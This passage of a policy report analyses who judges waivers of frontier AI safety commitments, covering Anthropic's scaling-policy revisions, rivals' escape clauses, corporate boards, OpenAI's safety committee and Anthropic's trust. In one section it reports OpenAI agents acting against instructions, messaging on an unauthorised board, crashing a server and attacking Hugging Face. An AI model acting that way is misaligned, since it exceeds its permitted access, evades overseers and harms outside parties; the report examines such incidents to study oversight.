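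Anthropic found that the pledge affected its own judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff had an incentive not to declare it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, argued that this distorted both risk assessment and planning. He saw no realistic way to protect model weights from the best-resourced states in the time likely to be available, unless development paused, perhaps for years. He also thought that nobody knew enough to write good commitments so far ahead. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the relevant risk was low. Nine months later, after a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

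Karnofsky preferred ambitious but achievable targets. Anthropic now publishes such targets in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but they are not binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, for example, the company set a goal in February 2026 of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for doing so. It then built an automated system to do this. The work may be good, but Anthropic itself compared the results and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early.

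Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow, and they valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some internal models as well as public ones. They also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. But they warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent. In their view, Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. They concluded that for now the company would in effect be "grading its own homework".

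The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before the company needed it, but accused it of breaking promises. He cited Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once rebuked a critic by saying that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were "very clear". Hubinger later said he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the first policy and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than version 3.0 did, and that this deserved criticism.

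Thomas also said that early discussion of something like version 3.0 was widely accessible to staff by January 2025. So when Anthropic restated its old pledge in May 2025, many of its employees could already read about possibly replacing it. The company may not have decided by then, and thezvi reports that the board approved the change only shortly before publication. But outsiders relied on the pledge for over a year without knowing it was under review, and an outside arbiter could have told them.

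Anthropic replaced a promise to stop with a promise to explain why it was continuing. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that this was a U-turn, but that is hard to accept. The company followed its own rules, since it had always reserved the right to revise its policy. It may also have had good reasons for the change, but it still approved its own release from the promise.

### Who decides under version 3.4

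Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, assigns most decisions to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the company's securities filings, still treated this version as current in mid-November.

The officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", proposes changes to the policy, approves development and deployment decisions, and receives reports of possible violations. Employees may send a report to another executive instead, and a report about the officer must go to at least one board member. This is like letting one government official draft the law, apply it and hear complaints about how it is applied.

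Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report and collect internal criticism. The chief executive and the officer then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Both bodies must approve the report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed, but the policy doesn't name anyone to decide whether the argument's role is major. The board must approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust. Anthropic can publish a change on the day it takes effect.

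Appendix A contains the three commitments that depend on competitors. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
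| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it does so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

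Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. The company fears this situation most, and it may also be the most likely. In his November essay on slowing down AI, Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up.

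Anthropic also decides whether the conditions hold. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell and will have to use its best judgement. Under the first promise, the company can stop delaying once it no longer believes its lead is significant, even if no rival has caught up. In the appendix, Anthropic adds that it remains free to be more cautious and would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

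### The threshold that moved

The definition of automated research determines which models count as highly capable, and so when the first two promises in Appendix A can apply. It also determines when Anthropic must seek outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report.

Before 2026, Anthropic had two thresholds in this area. A model crossed the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic kept only the higher one in version 3.0, defined as the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

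Anthropic then revised the definition twice. It described the changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, as mostly clarifications, but admitted that some changes to the threshold were substantive. The July revision addressed a case in which AI tools make research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but progress from other sources slows so much that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the beginning of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate.

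The July text gives two ways to reach the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Because AI progress compounds, doubling the pace means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9×. Two such years bring 9 × 9 = 81×, so one year at double the pace brings 81×.

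The definition of a normal year is therefore crucial, and Anthropic changed it between February and July. It had used the average pace of 2018–2024. Progress must now double both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such pace it has observed over at least three generations of models. If the average gain was 9× a year but the fastest unassisted pace was 12×, the requirement rises from 81× to 144×. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025. The company can raise the standard for judging later acceleration by attributing fast progress to its human researchers.

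There is a good case that these changes were clarifications. Anthropic published each one with an explanation, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) listed the new threshold among the changes to its policy. A company trying to detect runaway self-improvement shouldn't count a steady pace of progress as a sign of it. The company should also be able to act on a forecast, as the July text allows, because evidence of acceleration arrives only after the research that caused it. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If Anthropic had changed the threshold to avoid meeting it, it is unlikely to have told them this four months later.

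The case that Anthropic moved the threshold rests mainly on timing. The revision took effect on 8 July. Zinner reports that the evaluator METR, working from the unredacted August report, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations were inclined to doubt it. In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 times corresponds to a yearly gain of about 76×, short of the required 81×. With a margin that small, the choice of baseline could decide whether the threshold had been crossed, and Anthropic made that choice as the result was becoming clear.

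The November announcement doesn't fully answer this objection either. By then, reaching the threshold no longer triggered a halt, so Anthropic had much less to lose by admitting it than it would have had under the old policy. That supports Karnofsky's claim that the old penalties discouraged candour. It also means that Anthropic has yet to show it would declare that it had reached a threshold when it had more to lose. Anthropic also made the announcement in a securities filing, where misleading statements can lead to lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

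Nothing in this record proves bad faith, and the July change makes sense on its merits. But if a neutral body had made the same change, outsiders would not have had to guess at the motives behind it.

### Escape clauses at other developers

OpenAI's April 2025 clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because it applies only after a rival's release, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross a threshold. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but this requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

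A reviewer following the *Traffic in Transit* panel would establish for itself whether the rival had released such a system. It would then ask whether OpenAI had explained its estimate of the added risk in good faith, and whether the reduced safeguards were plausibly connected to that explanation. It would not replace OpenAI's estimate with its own. Such a review would stop OpenAI from acting on a rumour or using a rival's cyber model as an excuse to relax its biological safeguards. It would do little about an honest but overly optimistic estimate.

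Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 set a looser condition. The company recommended some safeguards for the industry, and said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols itself might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It set no threshold of danger that a rival had to cross, and a developer can nearly always find another that has not adopted similar protocols.

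Meta built marginal risk into its thresholds, so it needed no escape clause of this kind. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, it promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes it described, if it could not reduce the risk enough. If people could cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model, Meta's would not uniquely enable it. The threshold can therefore rise whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, and Meta would not have to issue a waiver that an arbiter might notice.

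### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, a step its critics had doubted it would ever take. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant paragraph. Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. By contrast, the pauses earlier that year, which Fortune (2026) reported in September, came after AI agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken real-world actions against instructions.

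Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was transferring more than 100 others. These are real sacrifices, but development continued in other ways. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see a serious sacrifice, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

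In April, thezvi's test was whether Anthropic would pause for an extended period at significant cost. He promised that if it did, he would publicly admit he had been wrong. Six weeks is probably too short to settle that.

The promise of "at least six weeks" is a safety commitment, and resuming early would require a waiver. Nobody outside the company has a formal say in whether to grant one. Nolan reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic also judges that progress, and Amodei specified no test in his paragraph on the delay that the new security or alignment work must pass. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve development plans, so they could presumably end the delay unless the board stopped them.

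The delay also has less procedural protection than the policy. To change the policy, Anthropic needs the board's approval and must publish the new text. Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as ones it hoped to "formalize over time", so for now he could drop the delay without amending any document. Outsiders might not know whether the delay was real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the six weeks on later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a sham, which may be true, but the public would then find out only if someone risked their job.

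A second promise in the essay has the same weakness. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research into more capable successors. Lifland thought this waiting period would do more than the delay if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered it hopelessly short. Amodei called it an experiment, which gives the company an easy way to end it. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI altogether if it came to believe it couldn't do so safely. This promise, the most important in the essay, depends only on what the company believes.

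### Self-judgment on the four tests

A developer that judges its own waiver has no independence. The financial stakes at Anthropic rose sharply in November 2026, when the company raised $81 billion in its initial public offering. Ortutay (2026) called the offering the largest on record in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some internal checks help. At least 200 employees can read the unredacted Risk Reports, staff can report violations anonymously, and the company may not use non-disparagement clauses to stop them from raising safety concerns. But most of the people involved in these checks work for the company and may own part of it.

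The developer has the most expertise of the possible judges, though not on every question. It knows its own models better than anyone else does, but it can still miss important changes in them. Anthropic told investors that it had once failed to identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened. A developer knows far less about its rivals' unreleased models and safeguards, yet most of the escape clauses discussed here depend on what rivals are doing. An outsider with access to several developers could judge those conditions better than any one of them.

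A developer can also decide a single case fastest when it is its own judge. Its chief executive can stop or resume training in an afternoon, without persuading an outsider that a danger is real. Changing the rules takes longer, and more than a year passed between the early discussions of version 3.0 and its publication. Speed helps most when a developer wants to become more cautious, and nobody proposes that it should need permission for that. A developer that wants to become less cautious can usually wait a few weeks for a decision.

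Resistance to capture hardly applies here, since the developer is judging itself. But how much the developer cares about safety can change. Its founders may be willing to give up revenue for safety, but later executives may not be, and new shareholders may press them to release models sooner. The written policy could stay the same, so an outsider would see the change only in the developer's decisions.

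### A flexible promise or a rigid one

The best argument for self-judgment is that a flexible promise the developer honestly keeps does more good than a rigid one it will break. Rigid promises about AI have worked poorly because developers set thresholds before anyone could measure them and required safeguards that nobody knew how to build. When such a promise becomes impractical, a company may quietly reinterpret it or refuse to admit that its model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund reasoned this way when they preferred version 3.0 to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its pledge and later used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

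Much of this is right, and it is a good reason to write flexible commitments. But someone other than the developer can still judge whether a flexible commitment has been met. Courts, for example, routinely decide whether drivers took "reasonable care". Anthropic could keep its requirement of a "strong argument" for safety and let someone else decide whether the argument was strong.

The perverse incentives also arise largely because the developer judges itself. Staff hesitated to declare that thresholds had been reached because the company both made the declaration and would bear the resulting burden. Anthropic dealt with this by reducing the burden. It could also have given the declaration to an outsider, who would not have had that reason to hesitate. An outsider would also not have the same temptation to understate marginal risk.

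Anyone can see when a developer breaks a rigid promise, and thezvi argued that public anger was what had enforced the old pledge. A promise to do what the developer "honestly" judges best is harder to enforce, because outsiders can't tell a sincere judgement from a convenient one. A developer that means to keep such a promise can't prove its sincerity, so it gains the least from making it.

In February 2026, Anthropic could fairly reply that no established organisation could do the job. That reply is weaker now that METR has examined the company's internal data and Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside its offices. Nor does the company defend self-judgment as permanent. In version 3.4, it says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. In his November essay, Amodei proposes letting governments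 block both releases and internal training. Lifland disagrees with much of the essay but supports that proposal, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work on the public's behalf.

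## Company boards and safety committees

A developer's board of directors is the closest thing to an outside judge that it already has, because directors have legal authority over the chief executive and most usually work elsewhere. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and a committee of directors at OpenAI can stop a release. How well such a body could judge a request to waive a safety commitment depends on how much its members learn about the models and whether they can stand by a decision that staff and investors dislike.

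### What a board can do and what it sees

A board can require that executives get its approval before changing a safety framework, including any commitment in it. It can also forbid a release or attach conditions to it. If the chief executive breaks a commitment anyway, the board can dismiss and replace them. Dismissal is the strongest of these powers but the worst suited to waivers, because the board would have to disrupt the whole company to reverse one decision about one model.

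Directors rarely rule on individual products, though. They work part-time, and the board of a large company typically meets several times a year to discuss papers prepared by executives. A chief executive who wants a waiver will therefore usually choose how to word the question and which test results to attach. If the executives believe they are complying with the commitment, as OpenAI's did over GPT-5.3-Codex, they may never ask the directors.

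Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to Piedmont Exedra, Elon Musk's lawyer alleged in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. A governance expert testifying for Musk said no board could accept this if it was true.

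### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors two main duties. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders, not for themselves. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. Courts generally find a breach of the duty of care only if directors were grossly negligent, and even then a company can exempt its directors from paying damages.

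Judges also defer to directors under the business judgment rule. They presume that directors without a personal stake acted in good faith and on proper information, and unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, they don't ask whether the decision was wise. Suppose a release would bring in $2 billion and the safety tests are ambiguous. If the directors study the results, a court is unlikely to rule against them whether they approve the release or delay it for three months, provided they can connect a delay to the company's long-term interests.

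Both companies are also public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit stated in its charter. The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Directors fulfil this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

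This balancing duty allows directors to make costly safety choices but seldom requires them to. Anthropic's directors could give up $1 billion in revenue to keep a commitment, and shareholders would struggle to challenge that decision. But the directors could also waive the commitment and keep the revenue. The statute gives the people who would bear the added risk no claim against the directors, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty.

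### The Boeing board

Directors must make some effort to learn about grave risks. Under the Caremark doctrine, named after a 1996 case about a healthcare company, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases. Boeing's directors faced one after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

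In September 2021, in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the shareholders' claim against the directors to proceed. At that stage the judge, Morgan Zurn, had to assume that their factual allegations were true. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no procedure for bringing safety concerns to the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash, the directors largely accepted the chief executive's assurances that the aircraft was safe, and did not seriously consider grounding it until after the second.

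The directors settled two months later without admitting fault. Their insurers agreed to pay Boeing $237.5 million, and the company promised to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety. The board had already created a safety committee in 2019, but in January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. One accident can't prove that the committee was useless, but directors can have a safety committee and still not know what is happening in the factory.

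An AI developer's board that never discussed dangerous models would risk a similar lawsuit. But a board that heard the evidence and then granted a reckless waiver would probably satisfy the *Caremark* doctrine, which concerns whether directors tried to inform themselves. Courts have also mostly used the doctrine to hold directors responsible for breaches of law, and many safety commitments are voluntary. California's SB 53 narrows that gap for published frameworks.

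### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board was in a stronger formal position than almost any other. It governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, so shareholders could not vote its members out. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

The directors held out for four days. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Fortune (2024), and it openly backed Altman. Good Morning America reported that Microsoft announced it had hired Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to lead a new AI department. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to follow them. Many had money at stake, since they had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors still had all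 their legal powers, but they might soon have had almost no staff.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to remove Altman and then signed the employees' letter. According to Fortune (2026), he testified in May 2026 that he had written a memo criticising Altman but later supported his return to save the company from destruction. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

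The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which examined 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that Altman's removal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the old board had expected its decision to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. KION reported that the review found the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The Letter Two's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion* (2024) noted that the directors had also moved fast, without warning stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond.

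This dispute is therefore an imperfect guide to how one over a waiver would go. Staff who revolted over the unexplained dismissal of a popular leader might accept a three-month delay to one model, and some might even welcome it, especially if the directors published their reasons. But refusing a waiver could cost staff and investors a great deal of money, and they now know that a threat to leave can work. A breakdown of trust also matters for safety, even if disagreement over safety did not cause it, because directors who doubt a chief executive's candour can't rely on his account of a model's test results.

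### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained promises about governance in return for not opposing it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of these promises.

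The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. This rule replaces the usual balancing duty with a stricter one. But a director who believes that humanity is safer with OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals can still defend a profitable waiver as a service to the mission.

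OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. Because the committee can stop a release without finding that anyone broke a rule, it is better equipped than an arbiter who can only enforce the text of a framework. Such an arbiter would have to accept an amendment that suited the developer, or argue with the developer over what an ambiguous phrase meant.

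The committee's power over other kinds of waiver is less certain. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, through a contract between the company and the foundation. But OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring. This matters because OpenAI's strictest promise is to halt the development of a model at the Critical level, while the memorandum expressly mentions halting only releases. The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not expressly require his consent.

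When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, so he helped to oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that he left in September. The new chair was Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board, but he may attend every meeting of the company's board and gets the information its directors regularly receive.

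For almost a year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The others had to supervise the company as foundation directors and help it succeed as company directors. They must take annual training on keeping these duties separate, but Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, doubted that people in this position could ignore the money. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Not For Private Gain adds that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

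The foundation had to appoint a second director of its own by late October 2026, and it chose Paul Christiano in September. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. Jordan News reported in *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) that he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. This makes him an unlikely choice for a company seeking a lenient judge. But he and Kolter are a small minority on the foundation's board, whose other members, including Altman, are all directors of the company.

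### How a decision reaches the committee

Suppose OpenAI wants to use its escape clause to relax its cybersecurity safeguards after a rival releases an unprotected model. Under the April 2025 framework, the request would go first to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. Staff give the group one report on what the model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, taking into account the risk that other developers' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards, though it should try to keep its proposals "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

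The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive can reject the group's advice or decide without consulting it, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. He also appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group can give expert advice, but it is too dependent on him to be an arbiter.

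The Safety and Security Committee comes last. Under the framework it "can review" decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decisions. A right of review is weaker than the approval right in the memorandum, because a waiver goes ahead unless committee members notice a problem and act in time, rather than waiting until they are satisfied. For major releases the practice seems closer to approval, since Kolter has testified that the committee sometimes asks for more data before its "final review".

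OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews any proposed change to the framework and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive accepts or rejects. The company's safety committee may therefore be able to block a model that meets every threshold but have no explicit vote when the chief executive changes the thresholds, although the unpublished contract might give it one. At Anthropic, the board must approve any change to the company's framework.

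### What the committee has stopped

When OpenAI restructured, the Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told Route Fifty that he expected the committee to have a "pretty active role" (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). The best evidence so far of its role is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Lopatto and Field reported from the courtroom that he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter also said that the committee's requests for information had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

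The committee has delayed models, which is more than anyone can show for most corporate safety bodies. But Kolter did not publicly identify the models, say how long the delays lasted, or explain what changed because of them. It's also unclear whether the company still wanted to release the models on the original dates. If executives were happy to wait, the delays are weak evidence that the committee could refuse them a waiver they badly wanted. There is no public evidence that the committee has permanently blocked a release.

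OpenAI's better-known delays of 2026 don't fill this gap. In September it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the decision to concerns from the company's researchers. The delay reflects well on the researchers and the executives who listened, but it doesn't show that the committee would have prevailed if the executives had refused to delay the model.

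The break-in at Hugging Face is more troubling. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents. OpenAI gave the committee oversight of its investigation, but only after the harm had occurred. A committee that reviews finished models before release may hear little about dangerous behaviour during training and testing, when some of the most important commitments apply.

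### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own staff. Its February 2025 framework uses alert thresholds to give early warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches a threshold, the company draws up a response plan. Bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust and Compliance Council review and approve the plan. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council.

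These people know the models well and can meet quickly. But they are executives judging their own company's work, so the councils are closer to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group than to its committee of directors. The framework also doesn't specify which council decides or what happens if they disagree. DeepMind's leaders had once wanted more independence, but in 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more autonomous legal structure.

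The board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is above the councils. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the shareholder votes, so they could replace directors who refused a waiver the founders wanted. OpenAI's shareholders have no such power over directors, which is an advantage of the foundation's control.

### Whether only insiders can act within days

Speed is one of a board's strengths, although defenders of self-judgment can argue that part-time directors can't follow a dangerous situation that may develop over a weekend. Directors can meet by telephone, and OpenAI's board removed its chief executive without the months of procedure that a court would need. Boards act slowly when nobody tells them that they have something to decide.

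Insiders don't always act when they have time to. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents began communicating on an unauthorised message board on 12 May 2026. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The staff had the access and authority to act on any of these dates but misjudged the danger, which someone less invested in finishing the evaluation might have seen.

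A decision to relax precautions can usually wait. In the Astra case, OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, at least ten days after pausing it. Ten days is long enough for a committee to read a report, question the staff and vote.

The objection has some merit in one kind of case, where keeping a safeguard is itself dangerous. If criminals were attacking hospitals with a rival's model, a developer might want to give defenders access to a stronger model before finishing the tests it had promised. A committee could prepare for this by keeping two members on call with the power to grant a waiver lasting a few days, which only the full committee could renew.

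### How boards score

Boards are more independent than chief executives, but still not very independent. An ordinary board owes its loyalty to the company, which profits when a safety commitment is waived. OpenAI's committee has a clearer duty to the public, and its chair has no seat on the company's board. But the foundation owns about 26% of the company, a stake that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, and it needs that money for its charitable work. Even a director who owns no shares might hesitate to enforce a commitment if doing so would reduce the value of the foundation's stake by $10 billion.

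Most directors of large companies could not tell a good safety argument from a bad one without help. Kolter and Christiano plainly can, but they have limited time. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, whereas Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee has any dedicated staff. Its few part-time members review the company's evidence and depend on the company to tell them what is missing. The memorandum requires the company to provide reasonable staff and resources free of charge, so the foundation could demand a small team of testers who report only to the committee.

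Boards can act quickly once they know about a problem, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but they are weakest at resisting capture. Directors work with the same executives for years, rely on them for information and may come to share their view of the competition. Staff and investors can also force out directors who resist, as they did with most of OpenAI's board in 2023, in less than a week and without any legal power to remove them. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would give many more people a reason to resent a board's refusal to drop a safety commitment.

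The attorney general's memorandum offers some protection, because neither side can end it alone and a court in San Francisco can hear disputes under it. But the attorney general can enforce only what OpenAI promised in it. He can't make the committee ask hard questions, and while its decisions stay secret, he may not find out if it stops. The committee could fix part of this by publishing each waiver request with its answer and reasons, leaving out dangerous technical details.

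## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and similar structures

Directors find it hard to refuse a waiver when the people who elect them would profit from it. Anthropic has tried to solve this by changing who elects most of its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who own no part of the company and choose four of its seven directors. The trust also has a few powers over safety policy. The trustees lose no money by refusing a waiver, but the founders, the employees and the board all have ways to get around them.

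### A trust without beneficiaries

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries and exists to pursue an aim. Its aim matches the public benefit stated in the company's charter, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

The trust owns one share of Class T stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, this share lets the trustees elect and remove the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the board's seats. The share gives the trustees no vote on general shareholder business and no claim on profits. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, as loops (2026) explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

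John Morley and his co-authors, lawyers who advised on the design, argued for the trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Directors of a public benefit corporation may give up profit for safety, but shareholders normally elect all of them, so a director who does this must answer to the people who would have received the money. Under this design, the trust elects most directors instead. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described how the company would phase in this power over time and as it raised more money.

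Someone must also be able to hold the trustees to their purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical article, quotes Morley and his co-authors as saying that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. If the trustees approved a reckless waiver, the company and these stockholders would have the clearest right to complain, but they would also be the most likely to have gained from it.

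### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked shareholders to give the founders voting control over most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The company went public on 19 November with five classes of common stock, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

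| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | None |
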